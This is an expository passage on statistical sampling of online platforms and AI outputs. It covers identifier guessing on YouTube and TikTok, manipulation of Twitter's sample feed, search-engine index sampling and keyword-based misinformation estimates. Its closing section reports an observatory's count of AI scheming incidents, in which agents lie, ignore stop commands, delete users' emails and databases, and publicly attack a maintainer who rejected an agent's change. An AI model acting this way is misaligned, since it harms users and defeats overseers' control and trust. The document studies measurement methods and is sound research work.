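They estimated that YouTube had 502 million videos in May 2011, or seven or eight per four-letter query. About fifty queries would find 400 videos, enough to estimate the total with a standard error of 5%. Shorter strings would have matched more than the 30 videos that YouTube returned per query, so YouTube's ranking would have determined which ones entered the sample.

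Zhou and colleagues also tested the search on three large collections of known video identifiers. It missed at most 0.3% of those with a hyphen in the right place. The missing videos were very new, blocked, deleted or private.

McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, guessed whole identifiers instead, much as pollsters dial random telephone numbers. Each guess consisted of ten random letters and one of the 16 permitted last characters. Because the search ignored capitalisation, each guess tested 2¹⁰ = 1,024 identifiers. Zuckerman, who worked on the study, reports about 32,000 identifiers per query, which would fit 32 guesses sent together. Over several months the researchers tested 18.7 trillion identifiers and found 10,016 videos, or one per 1.87 billion. Dividing 2⁶⁴ by 1.87 billion gives an estimate of about 9.9 billion videos in 2022, with a standard error of 1%.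 By December 2023 the team's estimate had risen to 13.3 billion.

Neither method can reach every video. Prefix sampling finds only those with a hyphen in the right place, and strings of ten letters cover only an eighth of all identifiers, because the others contain a digit, hyphen or underscore. This causes no bias if YouTube assigns identifiers at random, since the reachable videos are then a random sample of all videos. Zhou and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that every character was about equally common in each position. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that the two methods gave similar samples. This is good evidence for the assumption, because no identifier fits both patterns and the samples therefore shared no videos. The team now uses prefix sampling for its regular updates, which takes hours rather than months.

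Videos with few views made up a much larger share of the random samples than of other collections. Of the videos that Zhou and colleagues sampled, 14% had more than 1,000 views, compared with 89% and 52% in two collections that earlier researchers gathered by following links between related videos. In the 2022 sample, the median video had 39 views and about 4% of videos had 10,000 or more. According to Zuckerman, YouTube's recommendations favour videos with at least 10,000 views. Karkulahti and Kangasharju (2015) compared three ways of sampling YouTube, one of which used random identifiers, and also found noticeable differences in popularity.

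A study of recommended videos therefore can't estimate how common something is among uploads. A random sample of videos also gives a poor estimate of the rate per view, because the 400 or so most popular videos in a sample of 10,000 account for most of the views.

### Identifiers that contain the time

TikTok's identifiers are also 64 bits long, but most of those bits are predictable. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) report in *Just Another Hour on TikTok* that the first 32 bits give the second in which a user created the post, and the next ten give the millisecond. The remaining 22 bits have 4.2 million possible values. They compared the identifiers of 225,127 known posts and found that TikTok used only a few patterns in these bits, some of which probably identify the data centre. This left 504 identifiers to test for each millisecond.

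They collected posts from 5 to 6 p.m. UTC on 10 April 2024. An hour has 3.6 million milliseconds, so testing all of them took about 1.8 billion requests. Of the identifiers they tried, 0.8%, or one in 125, belonged to a post that existed or had once existed, compared with one in 1.8 billion for blind guesses on YouTube. Because people in different countries post at different times of day, they also collected one minute from every hour over 24 hours, and estimated that users created 269 million posts that day.

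Steel and colleagues say their method captures over 99% of posts. They base this on the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates how common unseen patterns are from those seen only once:

share of posts with an unseen pattern ≈ number of patterns seen exactly once ÷ number of posts examined

This came to 0.03%. However, the estimate applies only to posts like those examined, which came from sources linked to Canada, Germany, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. The researchers later collected posts under hashtags for four other countries, and their original patterns covered only 91% of the posts for Russia, 92% for Australia, 96% for Japan and 97% for India. The method still captures most posts, but 99% is probably too high for some regions.

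Zheng and colleagues use the timestamps to sample TikTok's whole history. They pick a random second since the platform's launch, try tens of thousands of random identifier endings for that second, and repeat. Every post has the same chance of selection if each chosen second gets the same number of guesses. If the researchers moved on after finding a fixed number of posts, posts from busy seconds would be under-represented. A sample takes months to collect, but TikTok's official tool for researchers is not a reliable alternative. In an audit they cite, over 55% of the videos from the tool's "random" option had been posted on a Saturday.

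### Items that no guess can reach

Guessing gives every item an equal chance of selection if the guesses are uniform, each item has one identifier, and the platform responds to every correct guess. Duplicates can violate the second condition. For example, some YouTube videos had copies whose identifiers ended in a non-standard character, and counting these would have given the originals extra chances of selection. Private and deleted items violate the third condition, which causes coverage error if they belong to the target population.

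TikTok's error messages show how large this gap can be. Of the about 12 million posts users created in the hour that Steel and colleagues studied, only 5.2 million were still accessible. Across both of their collections, 23% of posts had been deleted, another 23% were visible only to their creator, 7% were under review, and 1.2% had failed moderation. The share deleted rose from 12% after 26 days to 20% after 215 days, so the result also depends on when posts are collected.

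Suppose 0.1% of the accessible posts break a rule, and every post that failed moderation broke it too. The rate among all posts created would then be at least 0.43 × 0.1% + 1.2%, or about 1.2%, which is twelve times the rate among accessible posts. A researcher can use TikTok's error messages to estimate how many posts are missing, but can't do the same for YouTube, where a search returns nothing whether a video is private, deleted or never existed.

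A region-locked item's chance of selection depends on where the researcher's computer is. Zhou and colleagues sent queries from many locations and got the same videos each time. TikTok's message about cross-border restrictions appeared for only 0.01% of posts. A researcher studying political content in a country that censors it would still need to test the same identifiers from several countries.

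Platforms may also block researchers who send too many requests. YouTube has become stricter about this, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to companies collecting videos to train AI models. If blocked requests look like failed guesses, the estimated total number of videos will be too low. Blocking doesn't bias estimated shares if it is unrelated to what the videos contain.

Even with a nearly complete collection of posts, a good estimate depends on a reliable classifier. Steel and colleagues estimated that 18% of TikTok videos featured children, with a 95% interval of 13% to 25%. They had about 1.9 million posts, so sampling error was negligible and the interval's width came from uncertainty about their classifier. About AI-generated content, they found that 0.5% of posts were labelled as such, which is a minimum because some AI-generated posts had no label.

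### Twitter's sample feed

Twitter (now X) used to offer a free feed of 1% of public posts, so researchers didn't need to guess identifiers. Its identifiers also contained a timestamp, and the feed contained the posts that reached Twitter's servers between milliseconds 657 and 666 of each second. People normally can't control the exact millisecond at which their post arrives, so this looked like a random sample in which each post had a 1 in 100 chance of being included.

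*Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sample was easy to manipulate. Twitter gave the sender the identifier of each new post, which revealed when the post had arrived. A program could use this to learn the usual delay and time its next posts to arrive in the ten milliseconds that Twitter sampled. In late 2016 the researchers sent about 21,000 posts from 100 accounts, and 15,207 entered the sample. A random 1% sample would have included about 210.

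In one experiment, 1,222 of 2,000 posts with the hashtag #trump entered the feed and quadrupled the hashtag's apparent activity. An analyst who gave each sampled post a weight of 100 would have estimated about 122,000 posts instead of 2,000. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator fails here because that weight assumes an inclusion probability of 0.01, when the real probability was about 0.6.

The feed could also be unrepresentative without any manipulation. Pfeffer and colleagues ran a program that posted every 42 seconds, and none of its 4,512 posts entered the feed. If each post had an independent 1% chance of entering, the probability of this would be about 2 in 10²⁰. Automated accounts often post at nearly the same millisecond of the second each time, so most or none of an account's posts may enter the feed. If these timings are spread evenly across accounts, estimated totals can still be right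 on average, but clustering by account makes the usual margin of error too narrow. Drawing a random number for each post as it arrived would have been a simple fix.

Twitter's streaming feed let researchers request posts on a chosen topic. It returned every match until the matches exceeded 1% of all Twitter traffic, and then only a sample, drawn by an undisclosed method. For *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) requested posts about Syria for four weeks from both this feed and the Firehose, an expensive feed of all public posts. The streaming feed returned 528,592 of the 1,280,344 matching posts, or 41%, and its coverage dropped when the topic was busiest, so a graph of these posts would have understated the peaks. Random samples of the same size from the Firehose identified the ten most popular hashtags well, but in the streaming feed's posts the order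 of these hashtags was sometimes nearly reversed.

*When is it Biased?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu, 2014) then used the 1% feed to check the streaming feed for bias. Four years later, the 1% feed itself proved easy to manipulate. Twitter has since ended researchers' free access to its sample feeds. An AI developer offering a similar feed of model outputs could avoid both bias and manipulation by publishing the sampling rate and selecting outputs with random numbers that users can't predict.

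### Which AI outputs could be sampled this way

Guessing identifiers could work for an open gallery of AI-generated images. Suppose a gallery numbers its images in order up to 50 million. A researcher tries 10,000 random numbers and finds 7,000 images, of which 35 show a particular kind of forbidden content. The estimated prevalence among visible images is 0.5% (Wilson interval 0.36% to 0.69%), and the estimated number of visible images with that content is 50 million × 35/10,000, or 175,000. If moderators had removed the other 3,000 images for the same violation, the estimated prevalence among all images ever posted would be about 30%.

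A feed with longer identifiers can be practical to sample if the identifiers contain timestamps, as they do on TikTok. Grok's posts on X have such identifiers too, but so does every other post on X, and most successful guesses would therefore find posts unrelated to Grok.

Whether researchers can find private chats shared through a link by guessing addresses depends on the length of the random part of the address. With b random bits and N shared chats, finding one takes 2ᵇ/N guesses on average. The table assumes a billion shared chats.

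| Identifier | Number of items | Guesses per success |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 64 bits | 9.9 billion videos | 1.9 billion |
| TikTok, using the timestamp and known patterns | 269 million posts a day | 125 |
| Chat link with 80 random bits | 1 billion chats | 1.2 quadrillion |
| Chat link with 122 random bits | 1 billion chats | 5 × 10²⁷ |

At a thousand guesses a second, finding one chat with an 80-bit link would take about 38,000 years. Testing 32,000 links at once would reduce this to a little over a year, but collecting a sample of 10,000 chats would still take more than 10,000 years. A timestamp elsewhere in the address would not help, because the 80 random bits would still have to be guessed.

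Guessing these links would also breach privacy, since the random part of a private link works like a password. If a flaw made the links guessable, a researcher should report it to the company rather than use it to collect conversations. McGrady and colleagues did not publish their list of public YouTube videos, because most had only a few dozen views and their makers could reasonably expect to remain obscure. Zheng and colleagues planned to share full data only with researchers who agree to privacy terms, and to remove identifying details from the public version. Someone who sends a chat to one friend has an even stronger claim to privacy than someone who posts a public video.

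## Random samples through a search box: search engines and misinformation studies

Many collections let visitors search for items whose addresses nobody could guess. A researcher can run queries and save the results, but these are not a random sample, because some items match many queries and others match few or none. Computer scientists worked out how to correct for this in the 2000s, when search companies were competing over the size of their indexes. In August 2005, Yahoo claimed to index more than 20 billion documents. Google reported 8 billion, but announced at the same time that its index was three times larger than its competition's. Outsiders had no good way to check either claim.

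In 1998, Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder suggested sampling pages from a search engine by sending it random queries and picking a random result from each. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich (2006), in *Random Sampling from a Search Engine's Index*, tested this method on a small search engine they had built from 2.4 million web pages, so they knew exactly what it contained. More than half of the pages it picked were among the longest tenth in the index. Long pages match more queries because they contain more phrases, and an online word list, for example, matches almost any query.

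### Weighting each item by its chance of selection

Bar-Yossef and Gurevich kept the random queries but calculated each item's chance of being picked. The researcher builds a query pool, a fixed set of search queries, such as all five-word phrases in a large set of documents. They draw a query from the pool at random, submit it, and draw one of its results at random. They then find which queries in the pool return that item, calculate its chance of being picked, and weight it by one over that chance.

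For example, suppose the pool has three queries. Query 1 returns posts A and B, query 2 returns B, C, D and E, and query 3 returns only E. Posts B and E show the behaviour. Each query has a 1/3 chance of being drawn. Post E can enter the sample through query 3, with probability 1/3, or through query 2, with probability 1/3 × 1/4, for a total of 5/12.

| Post | Returned by | Chance per draw | Weight | Expected picks in 1,200 draws | Picks × weight |
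|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Query 1 | 2/12 | 6 | 200 | 1,200 |
| B (behaviour) | Queries 1 and 2 | 3/12 | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| C | Query 2 | 1/12 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| D | Query 2 | 1/12 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| E (behaviour) | Queries 2 and 3 | 5/12 | 2.4 | 500 | 1,200 |

B and E account for 800 of the 1,200 picks, so the unweighted share averages 67%. After weighting, every post counts equally and the share is 2,400 out of 6,000, or 40%, the correct share for these five posts. This is the Hájek estimator, with selection chances that the researcher calculates after the draw.

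If there is also a post F that does not show the behaviour and that no query returns, the share among all six posts is 33%, but the estimate is still 40%. Weighting cannot account for F, because F never enters the sample.

The exact weight for E requires the length of every result list that contains it. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich (2010), in *Efficient Search Engine Measurements*, use a weight that needs only the number of such lists:

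weight = number of pool queries with any results × number of results for the query drawn ÷ number of pool queries that return the item

E gets a weight of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 when it comes from query 3, and 3 × 4/2 = 6 when it comes from query 2. On average, E adds 1/3 × 1.5 + 1/12 × 6 = 1 to the estimated number of posts. Every other post also adds 1 on average.

Instead of picking one result and discarding the rest, the researcher can use every result and split each post's single vote equally among the queries that return it. Query 1 contributes one vote for A and half a vote for B, or 1.5 posts, of which 0.5 show the behaviour. Query 2 contributes 3 posts, of which 1 shows it, and query 3 contributes 0.5 posts, all showing it. The totals are 5 posts and 2 cases, again a share of 40%. With a large pool, the researcher does this for a random sample of queries. In tests by Bar-Yossef and Gurevich,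 using all the results cut the number of searches needed for a given precision by up to 80%.

### Finding out which queries return an item

Counting the queries that return an item is the hard part. A pool of billions of queries is too large to submit in full, but the researcher can use the item's text to narrow it down. If the pool consists of five-word phrases, the candidates are the phrases in the text that belong to the pool. The search engine may not return the item for all of them, because it may rank the item too low, hide it as a near-duplicate, or index only the beginning of a long page.

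Suppose the site in the example shows at most three results, and E drops off the end of query 2's list. Only query 3 now returns E, but E's text still matches both queries. A researcher who relies on the text gives E half a vote and finds 1.5 cases among 4.5 posts, or 33%, when the true share of A to E is still 40%. The general formula for this error in large samples is

estimated prevalence − true prevalence = covariance of y and v ÷ average of v

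Here y is 1 for items with the behaviour and 0 for others, and v is the share of an item's candidate queries that actually return it. In the example, v is 1/2 for E and 1 for the other posts. The estimated number of posts is too low whenever v averages less than 1, but the estimated prevalence is wrong only if v is related to the behaviour. That could easily happen on a platform that pushes rule-breaking posts down its rankings. Those posts would have a low v, so the estimate would give them too little weight and understate their prevalence.

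Bar-Yossef and Gurevich solve this with a few extra searches. They pick the item's candidate queries at random and submit them until one returns the item. If the item has M candidates and d of them return it, this takes M/d tries on average, so the number of tries divided by M is an unbiased estimate of 1/d. E has two candidates, one of which returns it, so it takes two tries on average. Dividing by two gives an average of 1, which is E's full vote.

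Search engines also return pages that don't contain the query, matching them on a synonym or on words that appear only in links to the page. The researcher can't tell from the page that these queries would return it, so Bar-Yossef and Gurevich ignore any result whose text doesn't contain the query. This keeps the weights correct, but pages returned only for these reasons can't be sampled. The loss could be large for images without captions, or on sites that match the meaning of a query instead of its words.

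On the home-made search engine, with a limit of five results per query, the corrected method estimated the number of pages to within 1%. An earlier method by Broder and colleagues, which relied on each page's text, was off by about 60%. In July 2009, the corrected estimates for two major commercial search engines were 3.8 and 3.5 times as high as those from the earlier method. Text-based weights caused only a small error in the estimated share of pages about sport, because v had little to do with whether a page was about sport.

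The 2006 paper also describes a sampler that needs no pool. It starts at any page, searches for a random phrase from that page, and picks a random result. If the result contains more phrases than the current page, the sampler moves there with a probability equal to the current page's phrase count divided by the result's. This keeps it from spending too much time on long pages. After enough moves, the sampler is about equally likely to be on any page it can reach. In the test, 1,000 moves per sampled page left a small bias related to page length.

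### Search forms with menus

Some sites offer menus instead of a free-text search box. A gallery of AI-generated images, for example, might let visitors choose a tool and a year and then show at most ten matching images. Computer scientists call such a collection a hidden database. Dasgupta, Jin and colleagues (2010) developed a way to estimate the size of a hidden database in *Unbiased estimation of size and other aggregates over hidden web databases*. Two of them, Zhang and Das (2016), set out the steps in a patent, *Just-in-time analytics on large file systems and hidden databases*.

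The researcher starts with a broad search and adds randomly chosen conditions until the form can show every match. Dividing the number of matches by the chance of ending up at that search gives an estimate of the total. Suppose the gallery holds these images:

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| X | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The researcher picks tool W with probability 1/4, sees all six images and estimates 6 ÷ 1/4 = 24. Tool X has too many images to show, so a researcher who picks it also picks a year. They reach 2025 with probability 1/8 and estimate 9 ÷ 1/8 = 72, or reach 2026 with the same probability and estimate 3 ÷ 1/8 = 24. The estimate is 0 for tool Y and 32 for tool Z. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 6 + 9 + 3 + 0 + 8 = 26, the true total.

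A single attempt can be far off, with a standard deviation of 21 images. The patent describes several ways to reduce the spread, such as moving on to Z after finding nothing under Y. Z's chance of selection is then 1/2, the estimate from Z is 16, and the standard deviation falls to 18. But a researcher who picks Z directly must check that Y is empty, or they will use the wrong chance of selection. To estimate prevalence, the researcher applies the same weights to the images with the behaviour and divides the result by the estimated total.

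Dasgupta and colleagues report that the method is unbiased and that a small number of queries is enough to keep the variance small. The variance depends on how evenly the menus divide the collection. If one combination of options contains most of the forbidden images, most attempts will miss it, and the few that find it will produce very high estimates.

If a search form reports the number of matches, a researcher can give every item an equal chance of selection by choosing each option with probability proportional to its count. In the gallery, an image made with X in 2025 then has a 12/26 × 9/12 × 1/9 = 1/26 chance of selection, the same as every other image. This method needs a count for almost every option at each step, which can take many searches. In *Leveraging COUNT Information in Sampling Hidden Databases*, Dasgupta, Zhang and Das reduced the number of searches by about a factor of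 ten, mainly by reusing earlier answers and choosing a better order for the menus.

### Where the assumptions fail

The most obvious obstacle is that search engines cap the number of results they return. Google once reported 77 million matches for "britney spears" but returned only 747. An item that ranks low for every popular query can be reached only if the pool contains a query specific enough to match few other items. Longer queries help. When Bar-Yossef and Gurevich tried their pools on Yahoo, 40% of single words had more matches than Yahoo would return, compared with 2% of five-word phrases. Real users' queries would make a poor pool because they tend to be popular.

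The site's ranking and filters also affect which items a query can reach. Both commercial search engines hid near-duplicates and extra pages from the same website by default. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich found that their queries could not reach about half of each index until they switched these filters off. If a site personalises its results, an item's chance of selection also depends on who is searching. The estimate then describes what one account can reach from one location, and the researcher has to use the same account when checking which queries return an item. Repeating the study with several accounts would show how much personalisation changes the estimate.

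Results may also change between calls. If a query returns an item on a random 80% of calls, for example, the repeated tries account for this automatically, as long as the researcher submits each query afresh. Lasting changes are worse, because if a post drops out of the results between the draw and the check, the researcher either needs more tries to find it again, and so gives it too much weight, or never finds it. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich assumed that the index stayed the same during a study, and noticed only slight changes in practice. But Liu, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregate Estimation Over Dynamic Hidden Web Databases*, point out that most real databases, such as those of Amazon and eBay, change often. Social networks change even faster, so researchers studying one should check each item soon after drawing it.

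Rate limits determine how large the sample can be. Search engines allowed each user a few thousand queries a day, and the best of the 2006 samplers needed about 2,000 queries for each page in a uniform sample. At 5,000 queries a day, a sample of 3,000 pages would have taken more than three years. The 2010 version was up to 1,500 times as efficient, which made the method practical for common properties. It showed that over 30% of indexed pages contained an advertisement. Measuring a behaviour that appears in one item in 100,000 would still take a very large number of searches.

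The most damaging mistake is to search for words that describe the behaviour itself. Suppose a site has 100,000 posts that quote a chatbot, and 1,000 of them quote a false answer. A pool of words such as "lied" and "made up" might reach 600 of the posts with false answers and 400 others. Even with perfect weighting, the estimated prevalence would be 60%. That is correct for the posts the pool can reach, but the prevalence among all the posts is 1%. A keyword search for AI incidents has the same problem, so it can find examples but can't measure their frequency. To estimate prevalence, the pool should consist of words that are equally likely to appear whether or not the model misbehaved.

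### Testing what a pool can reach

To find out how much a pool misses, a researcher needs items found in another way. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich built their pools from every fifth page in their collection and checked how many of the remaining pages the pools covered.

| Queries in the pool | Share of other pages covered | Queries with too many matches on Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 58% | 40% |
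| Three-word phrases | 97% | 16% |
| Five-word phrases | 87% | 2% |
| Seven-word phrases | 64% | 0.4% |

Single words did badly, probably because most words on a typical page are common and the 2006 sampler discarded queries with too many matches. Long phrases did badly because many pages contain none of the phrases in the pool. Five-word phrases were the best compromise, but they still missed 13% of pages.

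This test probably overstates somewhat how much of the web the pools cover, because the pages used to build and test them came from the same web directory and were all in English. A better test would use a second source that is independent of the search engine. On YouTube, for instance, researchers could take 400 videos found by guessing identifiers and submit the pool queries that match each one. If the search returned 240 of them, the pool would cover about 60% of videos (95% interval 55% to 65%).

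The researchers should also grade the 160 videos that the pool missed. If 5 of the 240 videos it reached showed the behaviour, and 16 of the 160 it missed, the search method would give a prevalence of about 2%, while the rate among all 400 would be about 5%. Researchers can measure prevalence directly from a random sample like this one. If their random sample is small or from an earlier year, they can still use it to test a larger sample drawn through search.

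Comparing several search engines gives another check. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich sampled pages from Google, Yahoo and MSN Search in early 2006 and looked up each page in the other two. Yahoo had 45% of Google's pages, and Google had 44% of Yahoo's. Both percentages describe the same set of shared pages, so the two indexes must have been about the same size, despite Yahoo's claim to have more than twice as many documents. (The samples came from special interfaces for automated queries, which reportedly used older and smaller indexes, and covered mainly pages in English.)

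The figures for MSN are less consistent. Compared directly, MSN's index was 43% as large as Yahoo's (22/51). But it was 84% as large as Google's, which would make it 82% as large as Yahoo's. At least one of the overlaps must be wrong by more than rounding, which a comparison of only two search engines could not have shown.

### Misinformation on six platforms

Studies of social networks usually rely on a much shorter list of keywords. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, tried to measure how much this affects the results. They collected posts in French, Polish, Slovak and Spanish from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube between 17 March and 13 April 2025. Fact-checkers chose about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and local politics. The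 researchers removed posts unrelated to public affairs with the help of an AI model.

The researchers drew 500 posts per platform from those collected for each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. The results therefore show roughly what share of views, rather than posts, went to misinformation. A junior fact-checker labelled every post, and a senior one independently labelled a random fifth. The two then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label.

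The denominator includes only posts that the fact-checkers judged to be misinformation, credible or unverifiable. It leaves out irrelevant posts, abusive posts and "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without containing an outright falsehood. Using all labelled posts as the denominator would lower the French estimate from 17.5% to 10.9% and the Spanish one from 5.0% to 2.4%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated each estimate under four assumptions about where the uncertainty comes from:

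- The baseline uses Wilson's interval, which reflects only the limited number of posts.
- The annotation estimate accounts for errors by the junior fact-checkers. The researchers counted how often discussion with the senior colleague changed each kind of label, then simulated similar changes to the posts that only the junior had seen.
- The retrieval estimate accounts for the choice of keywords. The software draws a new list of the same length from the original keywords, with replacement, so about 37% of them drop out and others count twice or more. It then resamples the posts that belong to the new list, recalculates the prevalence, and repeats the whole process 500 times.
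- The joint estimate combines the resampling of keywords and posts with the simulated label changes.

The table gives the prevalence of misinformation in per cent, with 95% intervals.

| Assumption | French | Slovak | Polish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.5 (15.9–19.3) | 7.6 (6.5–8.8) | 6.0 (5.0–7.2) | 5.0 (4.0–6.2) |
| Annotation | 19.7 (18.9–20.6) | 8.2 (7.7–8.7) | 6.7 (6.2–7.2) | 5.0 (4.2–5.8) |
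| Retrieval | 17.5 (13.9–21.2) | 8.4 (4.5–16.7) | 5.9 (3.4–8.3) | 5.1 (3.4–7.3) |
| Joint | 19.8 (16.7–23.1) | 8.9 (5.5–16.3) | 6.6 (4.0–9.2) | 5.0 (3.2–7.2) |

Resampling the keywords made the Slovak interval more than five times as wide, which suggests that a few keywords had a large effect on the result. Misinformation is clearly more common in Slovak than in Spanish according to the baseline intervals, but the joint intervals overlap, so the difference could come from the choice of keywords. French remains higher than the others, though only just higher than Slovak.

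The results by platform changed in a similar way:

| Assumption | TikTok | Facebook | X | YouTube | Instagram | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.1 (17.9–22.6) | 11.9 (10.2–13.9) | 8.7 (7.3–10.4) | 6.8 (5.4–8.4) | 6.7 (5.4–8.2) | 1.3 (0.7–2.2) |
| Retrieval | 19.8 (12.6–25.5) | 11.9 (10.1–13.8) | 9.1 (5.9–14.0) | 6.8 (4.4–9.5) | 6.7 (5.4–8.1) | 1.3 (0.6–2.0) |
| Joint | 20.7 (14.8–26.9) | 14.0 (12.0–16.0) | 9.3 (6.6–13.6) | 8.2 (5.7–11.0) | 7.6 (6.2–9.0) | 1.7 (0.9–2.6) |

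The widest intervals are for single languages on single platforms. For French TikTok posts, the baseline estimate is 43.1% (37.5% to 48.9%), and resampling the keywords widens the interval to between 23.0% and 52.9%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the choice of keywords matters more than labelling errors. They are probably right about the width of the intervals, but their method understates the uncertainty about labels. It treats the rates at which labels changed as exactly known, although they come from about 600 posts per language, 100 from each platform. For Polish Facebook posts, the annotation interval runs from 9.0% to 9.0%, presumably because none of the relevant labels changed in that small sample. By the rule of three, finding no changes in 100 labels is still consistent with an error rate of up to 3%.

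The joint intervals for French and Slovak are also slightly narrower than the retrieval intervals, even though the joint intervals are meant to include an extra source of error. One likely reason is that the simulation applies the same average error rates to every resample, which makes the resampled estimates more alike. The joint intervals are therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

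### What resampling keywords can and can't capture

Resampling treats the keywords as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones and shows how much the estimate would vary with a different draw. It also accounts for clustering, since posts that match the same keyword often repeat the same claim. If dropping one keyword changes the estimate a lot, the researchers need more keywords on that subject.

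But every resample contains only posts that the original keywords found. In the example with three queries, no resample can include post F. Resampling also misses misinformation that uses code words, appears only in a video's soundtrack, or concerns a subject that nobody put on the list. And when the sample contains no misinformation, every resample gives a rate of 0%. This happened with the study's Polish LinkedIn posts, for which Wilson's interval extends to 1.1%.

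Resampling the keywords also doesn't remove a bias that affects the whole list. About half of the keywords in this study were neutral, and the rest were "loaded", meaning ambiguous or associated with misinformation. Suppose that 5% of the posts found with neutral keywords contain misinformation, compared with 20% for loaded keywords, and that each half finds the same number of posts. The estimate is then 12.5%. Most resamples contain 40% to 60% loaded keywords, which gives estimates of 11% to 14%. If the neutral keywords are a better guide to what people see, the true figure is about 5%, well below this range. Publishing the prevalence separately for neutral and loaded keywords would show how much this matters.

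The platforms are hard to compare because the study collected their posts in different ways. It had keyword data only for TikTok, X and YouTube. The intervals for Facebook and Instagram barely changed under resampling because their posts had no keywords to resample, so this stability does not show that the collection was complete. LinkedIn supplied random samples, so loaded keywords did not affect which of its posts entered the study. This may partly explain its low rate of 1.3%, although a professional network probably does contain less misinformation than TikTok.

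### Data access under the Digital Services Act

LinkedIn's samples came from a request under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Article 40 lets researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections and public debate, and independent measurements of prevalence can show whether they are doing so.

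LinkedIn was the only one of the six platforms that provided random samples. For the others, the researchers had to use the platforms' own search functions or licensed tools from other companies. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that difficulty getting data delayed the study and made its results more uncertain. They call for faster procedures to settle cases where a platform refuses or delays a request. This account describes the system as it worked in spring 2025.

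Article 40 applies to an AI chat service only if the service counts as one of these platforms or search engines. X counts, so a researcher could request a random sample of Grok's public posts there. A chatbot with its own app is harder to classify. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, and a chatbot does not spread private conversations to the public. A chatbot that searches the web could instead qualify as a search engine, but researchers might then be able to request data only on conversations in which it ran a search. That limit would exclude most of the conversations relevant to a study of emotional reliance.

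Even where the law applies, a tool for searching a company's logs would leave researchers with capped lists and missing items. A random draw from the full logs would avoid both problems. To protect privacy, the company could let researchers grade the sample on its systems and publish only the counts, how the sample was drawn, and which conversations could not have been selected.

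## Counts of reported incidents without a denominator: the Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory uses keyword searches to find posts on X by people whose AI model lied to them, ignored their instructions or got round a restriction. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) found 698 such incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first. Nobody knows how many interactions these incidents came from.

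The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the model's developer or user. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour that is only disobedient or only covert, such as an agent openly ignoring a command to stop.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search collected posts that met three conditions:

AI term AND (scheming term OR reaction term) AND (image OR link to a shared chat)

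The AI terms range from "ai" to product names such as "claude". The scheming terms include "lie", "delete" and "without permission", and the reaction terms include "yikes" and a skull emoji. The researchers required an image or a link because they wanted transcripts, which are better evidence than a user's description.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
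| Posts that passed a screen by a cheap AI model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The researchers told the screening model to keep borderline posts. They could test it by grading a random 5,000 of the 3.2 million posts it discarded. But even if none of the 5,000 were credible, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 1,900 credible reports among the discarded posts, twice as many as the study found.

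A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A claim without evidence gets 2. A post with some evidence gets 3 or 4 if an ordinary error is still a plausible explanation. A score of 5, the lowest that counts as credible, requires a transcript or screenshot for which scheming-related behaviour is the more plausible explanation, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Under its instructions, the model must exclude honest mistakes, jokes and cases where the user provoked the behaviour on purpose, and choose the lower score when in doubt.

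Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The total would have been 182 with a threshold of 6, and 30 with a threshold of 7. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name.

To remove duplicates, the researchers' software grouped posts with similar summaries, then merged groups that described the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. People reviewed every group of three or more posts. A single story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails and ignored her commands to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 credible reports.

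Some duplicates remained in the count. The reviewers counted five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five separate incidents, although they described two as being about the deletion of a production database, two as being about a wiped codebase, and the fifth as a round-up of failures by several tools. The database deletion also seems to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, before the study period began. The count therefore uses the date of each post, which can be months after the event.

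### How well the grader agrees with people

To check the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts and the researchers compared their scores using quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores ÷ average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Nine AI models then scored the same posts three times each, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, at 0.77.

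By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was about as reliable a grader as another expert, not a better one. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which evens out some of their individual errors. If two experts agree at 0.70, a third who is equally good should agree with their average at about 0.76. The model may be slightly less reliable than an expert, since the researchers chose it as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts they used to report its score.

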